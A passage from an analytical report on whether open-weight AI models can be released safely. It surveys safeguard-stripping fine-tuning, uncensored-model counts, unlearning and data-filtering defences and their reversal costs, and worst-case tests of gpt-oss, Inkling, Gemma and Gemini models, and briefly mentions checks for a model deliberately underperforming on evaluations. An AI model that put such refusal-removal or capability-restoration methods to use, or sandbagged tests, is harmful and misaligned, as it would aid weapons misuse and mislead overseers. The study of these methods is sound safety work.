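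The same framework points out that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, let alone to retrain. Eight data-centre graphics cards were not enough for Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit to strip the safeguards from the largest Llama model, so they had to write separate code for a compressed version. But only the first person to strip a model faces this obstacle, because a skilled team can publish the result for people who could never have made it to download. Shah and colleagues' claim that outsiders can remove safeguards "with ease" is therefore well supported for small and medium-sized models. For the largest models, it holds for well-equipped teams, and for everybody else once such a team shares its work.

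Models sometimes help with harmful requests even when their safeguards are intact. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity despite the guardrails. That is far above the 5% in the Llama tests, but the two studies asked different questions and judged the answers differently, so the figures are not comparable. The pilot test still shows that an intact model can already give considerable help. For some requests, removing the safeguards therefore adds less than the safety gap suggests.

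### How common stripped models are

People routinely remove the safeguards from open models and share the results. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 models with one of those tags, compared with about 600 in 2024. It attributes the growth to newer methods, which have made removing safeguards much more accessible than when it took time and deep expertise.

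The creator of one popular program for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that he had removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). He also said that people had used his program to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in their being large.

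Counting uncensored models by tag is imprecise. Uploaders choose their own tags, so a count misses unlabelled models, as well as any that people keep on their own computers. It can also include several compressed copies of the same model, and models whose safeguards are only partly gone. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes how hard it is to find them among the vast number of models on platforms like Hugging Face. Its researchers had to trace how models descend from one another and which data people used to train them. The tagged models are a tiny share of the more than two million public models that Hugging Face already hosted in 2025.

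The counts are also weak evidence of harm, because some people just want a model that doesn't refuse to write violent fiction or discuss drugs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and describes highly motivated malicious actors as the greater concern. Ready-made stripped models reduce the need for skill, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research that found cybercriminals increasingly running malicious services on such models. If Google published a model above one of its thresholds, a stripped version would probably appear soon, and copies would remain even if hosting sites took it down.

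### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models with fine-tuning services share the weakness. The evidence is an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues that compromised both a closed model and an open one. Instead of restricting downloads, the paper proposes governing the hardware, for instance with chips that can verify and log the training runs they carry out.

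Other evidence supports the objection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which favours restricting the most capable models, cites another team that removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on TamperBench, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the flaws may not be unique to open models. The usual reply is that a closed model's provider can screen the training data, monitor the altered model and withdraw it.

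Screening is the weakest of these protections. Hossain and colleagues point to research in which attackers produced harmful behaviour with data that passed a provider's checks. Even harmless data can erode a model's refusals, so approving the data doesn't guarantee a safe result. The provider can test the altered model before the customer uses it, but some attacks produce harmful behaviour only when a particular cue appears, and the testers may not know the cue.

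Monitoring is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's refusals. The altered model still runs on the provider's machines, behind filters that fine-tuning cannot change. An attacker who has trained out the refusals must still get past those filters, using an account that the provider can investigate. This protection depends on the provider applying its filters to customers' models as carefully as to its own. Filters are also imperfect, so a patient attacker may still obtain some harmful answers.

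The clearest advantage of a closed service is that the provider can shut down an altered model, leaving the customer with no copy to keep, improve or pass on. This matters most when an attacker needs help over a long period, such as months of laboratory troubleshooting or a sustained campaign against computer networks. It matters less when one answer is enough, because shutting down the model doesn't take back what the attacker has already learned.

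The reply therefore shows that hosted fine-tuning is safer than open release, but not that it is safe. The objection is right that a company gains much less than it supposes by withholding the weights of a dangerous model if it lets any customer retrain the model without effective checks. The company still has a reason to withhold the weights, because fine-tuning is an optional feature. In a table of access options, *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of a model that customers can build into their software, and OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of one that they can also fine-tune. A provider that cannot make fine-tuning safe for a model above a threshold can stop offering it for that model or limit it to vetted customers, but it loses both options once the weights are public.

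## Whether dangerous abilities can be kept out of a released model

Refusal training hides dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the weights. If developers could remove that knowledge, or avoid training it in, they could release a model that was capable in most subjects and had nothing dangerous for an attacker to uncover. The case for withholding weights therefore depends on how hard it is to restore a missing ability.

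### The cost of restoring an ability

The demanding standard that Shah and colleagues set for removal, which they call the "gold standard", can be expressed as a ratio:

restoration ratio = cost of restoring the ability ÷ cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it

For refusal training, the ratio is close to 0, because a few examples can undo the refusals, while a model with no virology knowledge would need far more examples to learn some. The standard requires complete removal, which gives a ratio of about 1.

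A ratio of 1 can still be weak protection. A model trained on most of the internet except virology has already learned the language, chemistry and general biology, so it may need little extra money or data to learn virology. Meeting the standard is a strong defence only if the ability takes a lot of money or data to learn, so the absolute amounts matter as much as the ratio.

### Unlearning after training

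Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one on the dangerous subject and one on everything the model should still know. A widely used method, RMU, changes the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it converts text into while producing an answer. Further training pushes the representations of dangerous text towards a random direction and holds those of ordinary text in place. The model then guesses or produces nonsense when asked about the dangerous subject.

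In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RMU models on ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject, and most of the hazardous abilities came back. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives figures that can be used to estimate the ratio. The paper used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an ordinary model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with medical words and passages blanked out needed 13 times as much as an RMU model, which gives a ratio of about 0.08. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, for a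 ratio of about 0.67. The second comparison makes RMU look better because the model trained without medical documents had already learned some medicine from passages in other documents.

Better unlearning methods may not be enough to keep dangerous abilities out of a released model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do at release from how readily it can learn afterwards. In tests on a model with 2 billion weights, suppressing an ability did not prevent the model from acquiring it later. The paper proposes finding and blocking the routes by which further training would teach the ability. A more basic obstacle, described in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), is that the same knowledge can be harmful or useful depending on the context. A vaccine designer and a weapon-maker may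 both want to know how a virus evades the immune system, and no edit to the weights can separate the two uses.

### Training for tamper resistance

Unlearning does not train a model to resist later attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced a method called TAR to add this training. It begins with a form of unlearning similar to RMU. The developer then simulates attackers who fine-tune the model on dangerous text, measures how much of the ability returns, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the next attack recovers less. After many rounds, fine-tuning should no longer restore the ability.

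The team tested TAR against 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning, and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. In the abstract of the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) are more cautious and refer to "hundreds of steps".

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and a related method, RepNoise, on their developers' released models, using only the kind of attack each method was supposed to stop. On a biology test with four options per question, the TAR model scored about 25%, no better than guessing. In the original evaluation, two of three fine-tuning attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random numbers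 used in training. The best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

RepNoise failed in a similar way. Its developers had tested it with the training examples in a fixed order, so they could not see how much the outcome varied. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, some runs left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

One version of TAR scored above 45% even without fine-tuning, once the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this, but it damaged the model enough to defeat the purpose of releasing it. The model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish, and it scored 5% on a test of school mathematics, against 74% for the unprotected model.

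Variation between runs favours the attacker, who can try repeatedly and keep the best result. A developer therefore needs to know the worst outcome over many attempts, and the average can be very misleading. Claims about tamper resistance should be as specific as the safe ratings that Qi and colleagues compare them to. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

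Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple methods get past defences against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights.

### Deep Ignorance

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text so that they don't have to remove the knowledge from the model later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the main study of this method. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats.

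The researchers' filter had two stages. A simple program checked every document against a list of terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biothreat-related subjects. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then separated the relevant material in the remainder from documents such as news stories that mention a pathogen in passing. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

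The filtered models did no better than chance on biothreat-related questions when judging each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when given all the options together, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities, which they measured with tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

When fine-tuned to learn the missing material, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid those other safeguards but restored none of the filtered knowledge. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent and not just hidden.

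Filtering has a restoration ratio of about 1 almost by definition, since a well-filtered model never had the ability. In absolute terms, though, restoring the ability costs little. The fine-tuning text amounted to about 0.06% of the model's training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, and the essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates about $200.

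O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but they think data may be the greater obstacle. The harmless stand-in datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that good text for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They also say nobody knows how good the text would have to be. Later teams can avoid this expense, like the difficulty of stripping a very large model, if the first team shares its dataset or the retrained model.

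An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt without changing the weights. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models then did well, because they had learned to read scientific text, though not these facts. Software that searches the web could supply such passages automatically.

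How much this matters is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. But finding a passage is only part of the work. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than a knowledgeable one. Researchers have not yet measured the difference on complex, realistic tasks.

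Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. Fine-tuning undid this protection as well, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

The models were also weak by design. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version answered about half the questions on a standard biothreat-related test, and none could compete with other open models of its size. The study therefore shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a subject, but not that a filtered version of a leading model would be unable to help with a weapon. Large developers do some filtering, and Google has reported it for Gemma, but O'Brien and colleagues complain that none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

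### The best results of 2026

Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by blanking out individual words and passages and keeping the rest of each document. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how little a model knows at release. The two methods differed much less in how hard the model was to retrain, which took about nine times as much medical text after blanking out passages as after removing documents.

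Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using the removed documents as negative examples. Most of the training proceeds normally on filtered text, but at regular intervals the developer adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. They compared the amount of medical text that models needed to catch up with an unfiltered model:

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone (tokens) | Filtering and suppression (tokens) | Ratio |
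|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

A ratio of 20 exceeds the gold standard, since the model is harder to train in the subject than one that was never trained on it. But 2.09 million tokens is about twenty books of text, or 0.010% of the model's training data. When the researchers continued fine-tuning past that point, the suppressed model lost its advantage on medical questions over a model trained with medical passages blanked out.

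These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, an ability that probably recovers sooner than the ability to answer specialist questions.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict how proteins behave, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80.

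Results at different model sizes help predict what would happen with much larger models. In the protein study, restoring the ability took roughly three to six times as much computing power in a model 4.6 times as large. That is about what one would expect if both models needed the same amount of data, because a larger model uses more computing power per token. The filtering column in the table likewise barely changes as the models grow.

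The essay's estimate for restoring a filtered model with 7 billion weights is $200. If the cost keeps rising in proportion to size, restoring one with 700 billion would cost about $20,000. In the essay's scenario, the cost must stay above $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improves, cutting costs by a factor of 1.4 a year, the cost today would have to be about $27,000. If training methods also improve at their recent rate, costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, and the cost today would have to be about $700,000. Filtering alone would fall slightly short of the first figure and far short of the second.

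Suppression during training looks more promising. As the models in the table grew ninefold, the medical text needed to restore the ability grew fivefold, so the compute required rose nearly fiftyfold. If that trend continued, restoring the ability in a very large model could take substantial compute. But the trend comes from four small models and a harmless subject, and Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that it extends to larger models or real hazards.

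The cost of training a suitable model from scratch limits how much protection any such barrier can add, because nobody would pay more than that to restore an ability, and that cost is also falling. The essay adds that AI agents increasingly supply the engineering skill that tampering requires, and that another $10,000 may not deter people who can pay for the laboratory work behind a biological weapon.

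### Biology, cyberattack and manipulation

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up without specialised knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it.

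Biological weapons knowledge is a relatively good candidate for exclusion from a model, since much of it is in specialist literature. But it is hard to separate from useful science. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppressing medical knowledge also made the models worse at biology, though less so than at medicine. A model without knowledge of virology would be of little use to many vaccine researchers.

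A developer could publish a model without the dangerous knowledge and keep a complete one on its servers for vetted users. Gradient routing, a training technique, might produce both from a single training run by confining the dangerous knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer deletes from the public copy. Shah and colleagues mention the technique but say it is not yet clear how much it reduces general ability.

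Filtering the training data is much less suited to preventing cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders both need to read code, find errors and write working programs, and Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of a skill that is valuable for legitimate work but open to misuse. A developer could filter out descriptions of known attacks, but a model that programs well could probably work out many of them or look them up. Removing its programming skill would remove one of the main reasons to use the model. Manipulation is similarly hard to filter out, because persuasion depends on ordinary language and an understanding of people, which appear throughout the training text.

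Even if filtering kept dangerous biology abilities out of a leading model, that would not be enough to make the model safe to release. It would also have to be below Google's thresholds for cyberattack and manipulation, and filtering can do little to keep it below them.

### A result that would weaken the case

The case for withholding weights would be much weaker if a developer built a model that was close to the best closed models in general ability but could not materially help with a biological weapon, even after a determined attempt to teach it. Outside teams would have to make that attempt, and be free to choose their methods, combine fine-tuning with search tools and keep the best of many tries. They would also need to measure how much the model actually helps people, since a multiple-choice score is only a proxy for that. Restoring the ability, including getting the data, would have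 to cost more than people with low to medium resources, the group in Google's biological threshold, could afford, and this would have to remain true for years as computing became cheaper.

No result so far comes close to showing that dangerous abilities can be kept out of a released model. The largest language model in the experiments on filtering training data had 6.9 billion weights, and reversing its safeguard would cost at most a few hundred dollars in computing if the attacker had suitable data.

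Keeping dangerous abilities out of a released model would not change the rule about models above a threshold, but fewer models would fall under it. A model that could not be made dangerous at a realistic cost would count as below the biological threshold, however capable it was in other subjects.

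## How developers test a model before releasing its weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs to know what an attacker could turn the model into, but testing it as released reveals little about this. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, scored 0 on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, but it scored higher than human experts after OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might.

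### Elicitation and the safety margin

Testers use elicitation to find out the most a model can do. They try better prompts, allow more attempts, and add tools such as a web browser or a scaffold, software that helps a model plan and work through a task in steps. For an open-weight model, they should also try fine-tuning. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise.

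A success in testing proves that the model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers missed the right method. Test results are therefore a lower bound on ability, and a decision to release weights needs an upper bound. The model stays below the threshold if

measured ability + ability the testers missed + later gains < threshold

and the developer can measure only the first of these terms. In Google DeepMind's approach, evaluations supply the measurement, elicitation keeps the missed ability small, and the alert thresholds leave a margin for the rest.

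That margin does much less for an open model. Suppose that a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the threshold, and that Google sets its alert at 70. A model scores 66, but the testers have missed 3 points of its capability, and better tools add 4 points a year. A year later, Google's tests give 70, which sets off the alert, while the true figure is 73. If the model is closed, Google still has time to add safeguards. If Google has published the weights, the alert changes nothing for the downloaded copies, which pass 80 during the third year. In practice, gains may level off and no score corresponds exactly to a threshold, but the margin for an open model still has to last as long as people use the copies.

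### The attacker OpenAI simulated

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest published example of such a test. The OpenAI team carried out worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, before its release in August 2025.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To find out what the most sophisticated attackers could achieve, they used OpenAI's best methods. These rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

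The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and when the tuning was mild, the model kept its scores on tests of general ability, such as a set of graduate-level science questions.

In the second stage, the team tried to make the model better at biology and cyberattacks. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold there and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

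### The biology tests

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. They combined public sets of biology questions with OpenAI's own datasets, including one on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. Assembling some of this data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

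They then ran four tests of their own.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how, some with answers that are hard to track down | 80%, using the experts' most common answers | One point above o3 |
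| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in protocols that experts had used themselves and that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Ahead of the other open models |

On every test in the table except Tacit Knowledge, the fine-tuned model scored below a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. That version stood in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

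SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. They covered work with dangerous pathogens, methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on these tests, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The biology-trained gpt-oss mostly had only a small lead over other open models. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three other open models on the Gryphon questions. It had a clear lead on TroubleshootingBench, but gpt-oss already had one before the biology training.

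Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which are also the steps an ordinary attacker could most easily copy. The specialised biology training contributed less. The team also tried using more computing power when running the model, by having many copies answer each question and taking the most common answer, but the scores did not change.

The experiment also bears on filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made that cut, after removing the refusals from both. The two did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset is much weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result is only weak evidence about thorough removal. The team inferred from the result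 that an attacker might not gain much by quickly training gpt-oss on the missing half.

### The cyber tests

For cyberattacks, the team trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared program or system to find hidden text. The model had a command line with security tools and a web browser, and the team blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five simulated networks in which the model had to combine several steps into a complete attack.

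After the training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3. In the simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless the testers gave them hints.

The two steps that had helped in biology did not help with the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of this kind, so a little more training on security puzzles could not do much to correct these problems.

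The team also tried training on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and having gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

A real attacker can simply keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

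Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. With α at 0.5, the chance is only about 28%. On the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer might well make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network probably would not, because each failure could expose them.

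### The decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's equivalent of a CCL is "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that lets them create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas, so the argument for release was roughly

fine-tuned gpt-oss ≤ o3 < High

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after OpenAI fine-tuned the model with training methods it calls "field-leading".

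This argument was strong for cyber in August 2025, when models failed even the easy simulated networks, but it was weaker for biology. The fine-tuned model was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests, so any safety margin depended on how far o3 was below the threshold, which the comparison does not measure. That gap may have been small, since OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

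OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss for this comparison, so it probably underestimated the other models and overstated what gpt-oss would add. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

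The researchers acknowledge that their tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities. Their training data was small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, and other researchers had already got better results from systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Reinforcement learning is also better at sharpening reasoning than at adding knowledge, so an attacker who trained the model on the documents that OpenAI filtered out might get better results. Some scores are uncertain by several points, which is large compared with a three-point lead over a rival.

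Even so, the study sets a much higher standard than measuring how often a released model refuses. Few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods, and the study tested what the model could do as well as whether it would comply.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released the weights of Inkling in July 2026 and of the smaller Inkling-Small two weeks later. Inkling has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it mainly set out to determine whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

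Thinking Machines Lab tested its Inkling models in three ways. Its staff measured what the models knew about weapons and cyberattack and whether they could apply that knowledge, and also tested for more ordinary kinds of misuse. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, with FAR.AI responsible for weapons and cyberattack. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the tests included variants with their refusals suppressed, to estimate their underlying ability. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was not likely to add material risk, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the same conclusion for the smaller model.

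Inkling's general scores make this plausible. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, it scored 63.8%, against 82.7% for GLM 5.2, an open model that was already available to download. Inkling scored 78.0% on a set of adversarial prompts that tests safeguards, the best result of the six open models in the company's comparison. That score is useful to a business that wants a well-behaved assistant, but it doesn't measure how a copy without refusals would behave.

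OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both modified their models before judging them. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a fixed threshold and with other open models, while Thinking Machines Lab relied mainly on the comparison with other open models. That comparison cannot show that a model is below a CCL, because all the models compared could be dangerous. Whether it is still the right test depends on how much weight to give marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models.

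The company calls a finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". Besides comparing scores, it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Inkling-Small shows why accessibility matters. It scored 80.2% on a standard test of fixing software bugs, slightly more than Inkling's 77.6%, and its compressed version runs on one data-centre graphics card, while Inkling's needs four. A release like this can give many more people access to an existing ability without raising the highest score on any test.

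### Gemma and CellGemma

Google's open models are weaker than its closed ones. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the Gemma models as "lightweight" and the Gemini models as Google's "most intelligent". Gemma models may therefore get only the Framework's lighter check. The difference also lets Google argue indirectly, as OpenAI did with o3, that if the current Gemini model is below a CCL, a much less capable Gemma model should be too, probably even after fine-tuning. Google's published assessments of its closed models could support this argument. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research.

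Direct evidence of the harm a Gemma model could do would have to come from testing a modified copy. Wallace and colleagues cite the first Gemma models, from 2024, as an example of the older practice of estimating harm from how often a released model refuses unsafe prompts. Google tested Gemma 4 without filters, but those tests would provide direct evidence only if the testers had also trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts.

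An assessment of Gemma 4 like OpenAI's would remove the refusals, train the model on biology and security tasks, give it a browser and a good scaffold, and compare the result with the CCLs and other open models. It would also cost less, because the largest Gemma 4 has about a quarter as many weights as gpt-oss-120b, so each round of training needs less computing power. For the same reason, an attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined could do much more training on Gemma.

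CellGemma, which Google released in December 2026, needs a different kind of test. The user supplies a list of a cell's 1,000 most active genes and a treatment, such as a drug or a genetic edit, and the model predicts how the genes' activity will change (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). Google built it from one of the small Gemma 4 models using data on more than 564 million cell states. Anyone may download it, and it runs on a single workstation graphics card.

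CellGemma's accuracy is uneven. Google measured the correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 is perfect, and compared it with the score of a simple baseline that predicts the average effect. CellGemma beat the baseline in all 32 comparisons. It scored 0.76 against the baseline's 0.56 in the best case, and 0.15 against 0.13 in the worst.

CellGemma doesn't chat or answer questions, so the usual tests of biological uplift cannot measure it, and a low refusal rate would be meaningless. The case for releasing it has to depend on what people could do with its predictions. An amateur who wants to build a biological weapon has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it, and predictions of gene activity help with none of these steps. The uplift is probably very small for the people Google's biological threshold is about. A trained biologist with a laboratory could do more with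 the predictions, and might also connect CellGemma to a general-purpose model that can interpret them, so a thorough test would include the two models working together.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, its closed flagship model of autumn 2026, had reached the company's biological and cyber thresholds. This finding is enough to reject the claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, but it does not prove that the model gives dangerous uplift.

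In the safety report it published in October, Google describes the possible routes to harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, then assesses the model against the CCL and the TCL. The report also covers further fixed-question tests, testing by outside organisations, and a check for "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". This check matters for elicitation because a model that recognises a test and holds back will score below its real ability, and its developer may then mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

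A separate part of the report covers safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, including how much harmful use they catch and how well they resist jailbreaks. A developer needs this evidence once it can no longer argue that its model is harmless. The evidence would not help justify publishing Argon's weights, because the safeguards would no longer work once the weights were public.

Google instead controlled who could use Gemini 4 Argon. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the model went first to a selected group of cyber defenders through Google's Fairwind Program. Google says the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Open weights would have given everyone the same guardrail-free access, including people who would exploit the flaw.

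Anthropic had reached a similar point with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company said that, because the model's scores had improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would make it easier for people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. It therefore released the model with stronger protections, which it called a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

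Caution of this kind does fairly little harm when a model is closed. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, some users met unnecessary filters, which the company could relax later. A developer that is equally cautious about an open model has to give up the whole release, because no set of protections would let it publish the weights while it finds out more. If it withholds weights whenever it cannot rule out danger, it will probably withhold some harmless models. Given the scale of harm that the CCLs describe, that is still better than waiting for proof of danger and sooner or later publishing a dangerous model. Google still has a reason to develop more informative tests. Without them, its open releases could end because the tests had become too easy to rule out danger, even if its models were harmless.

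The finding also affects models weaker than Argon. As long as Google's flagship was clearly below a threshold, Google could infer that its open models were below it too. If Google cannot rule out that Argon has reached the threshold, it can no longer make that inference, and a future Gemma model that is nearly as capable as Argon will need its own worst-case tests.

### Vague thresholds

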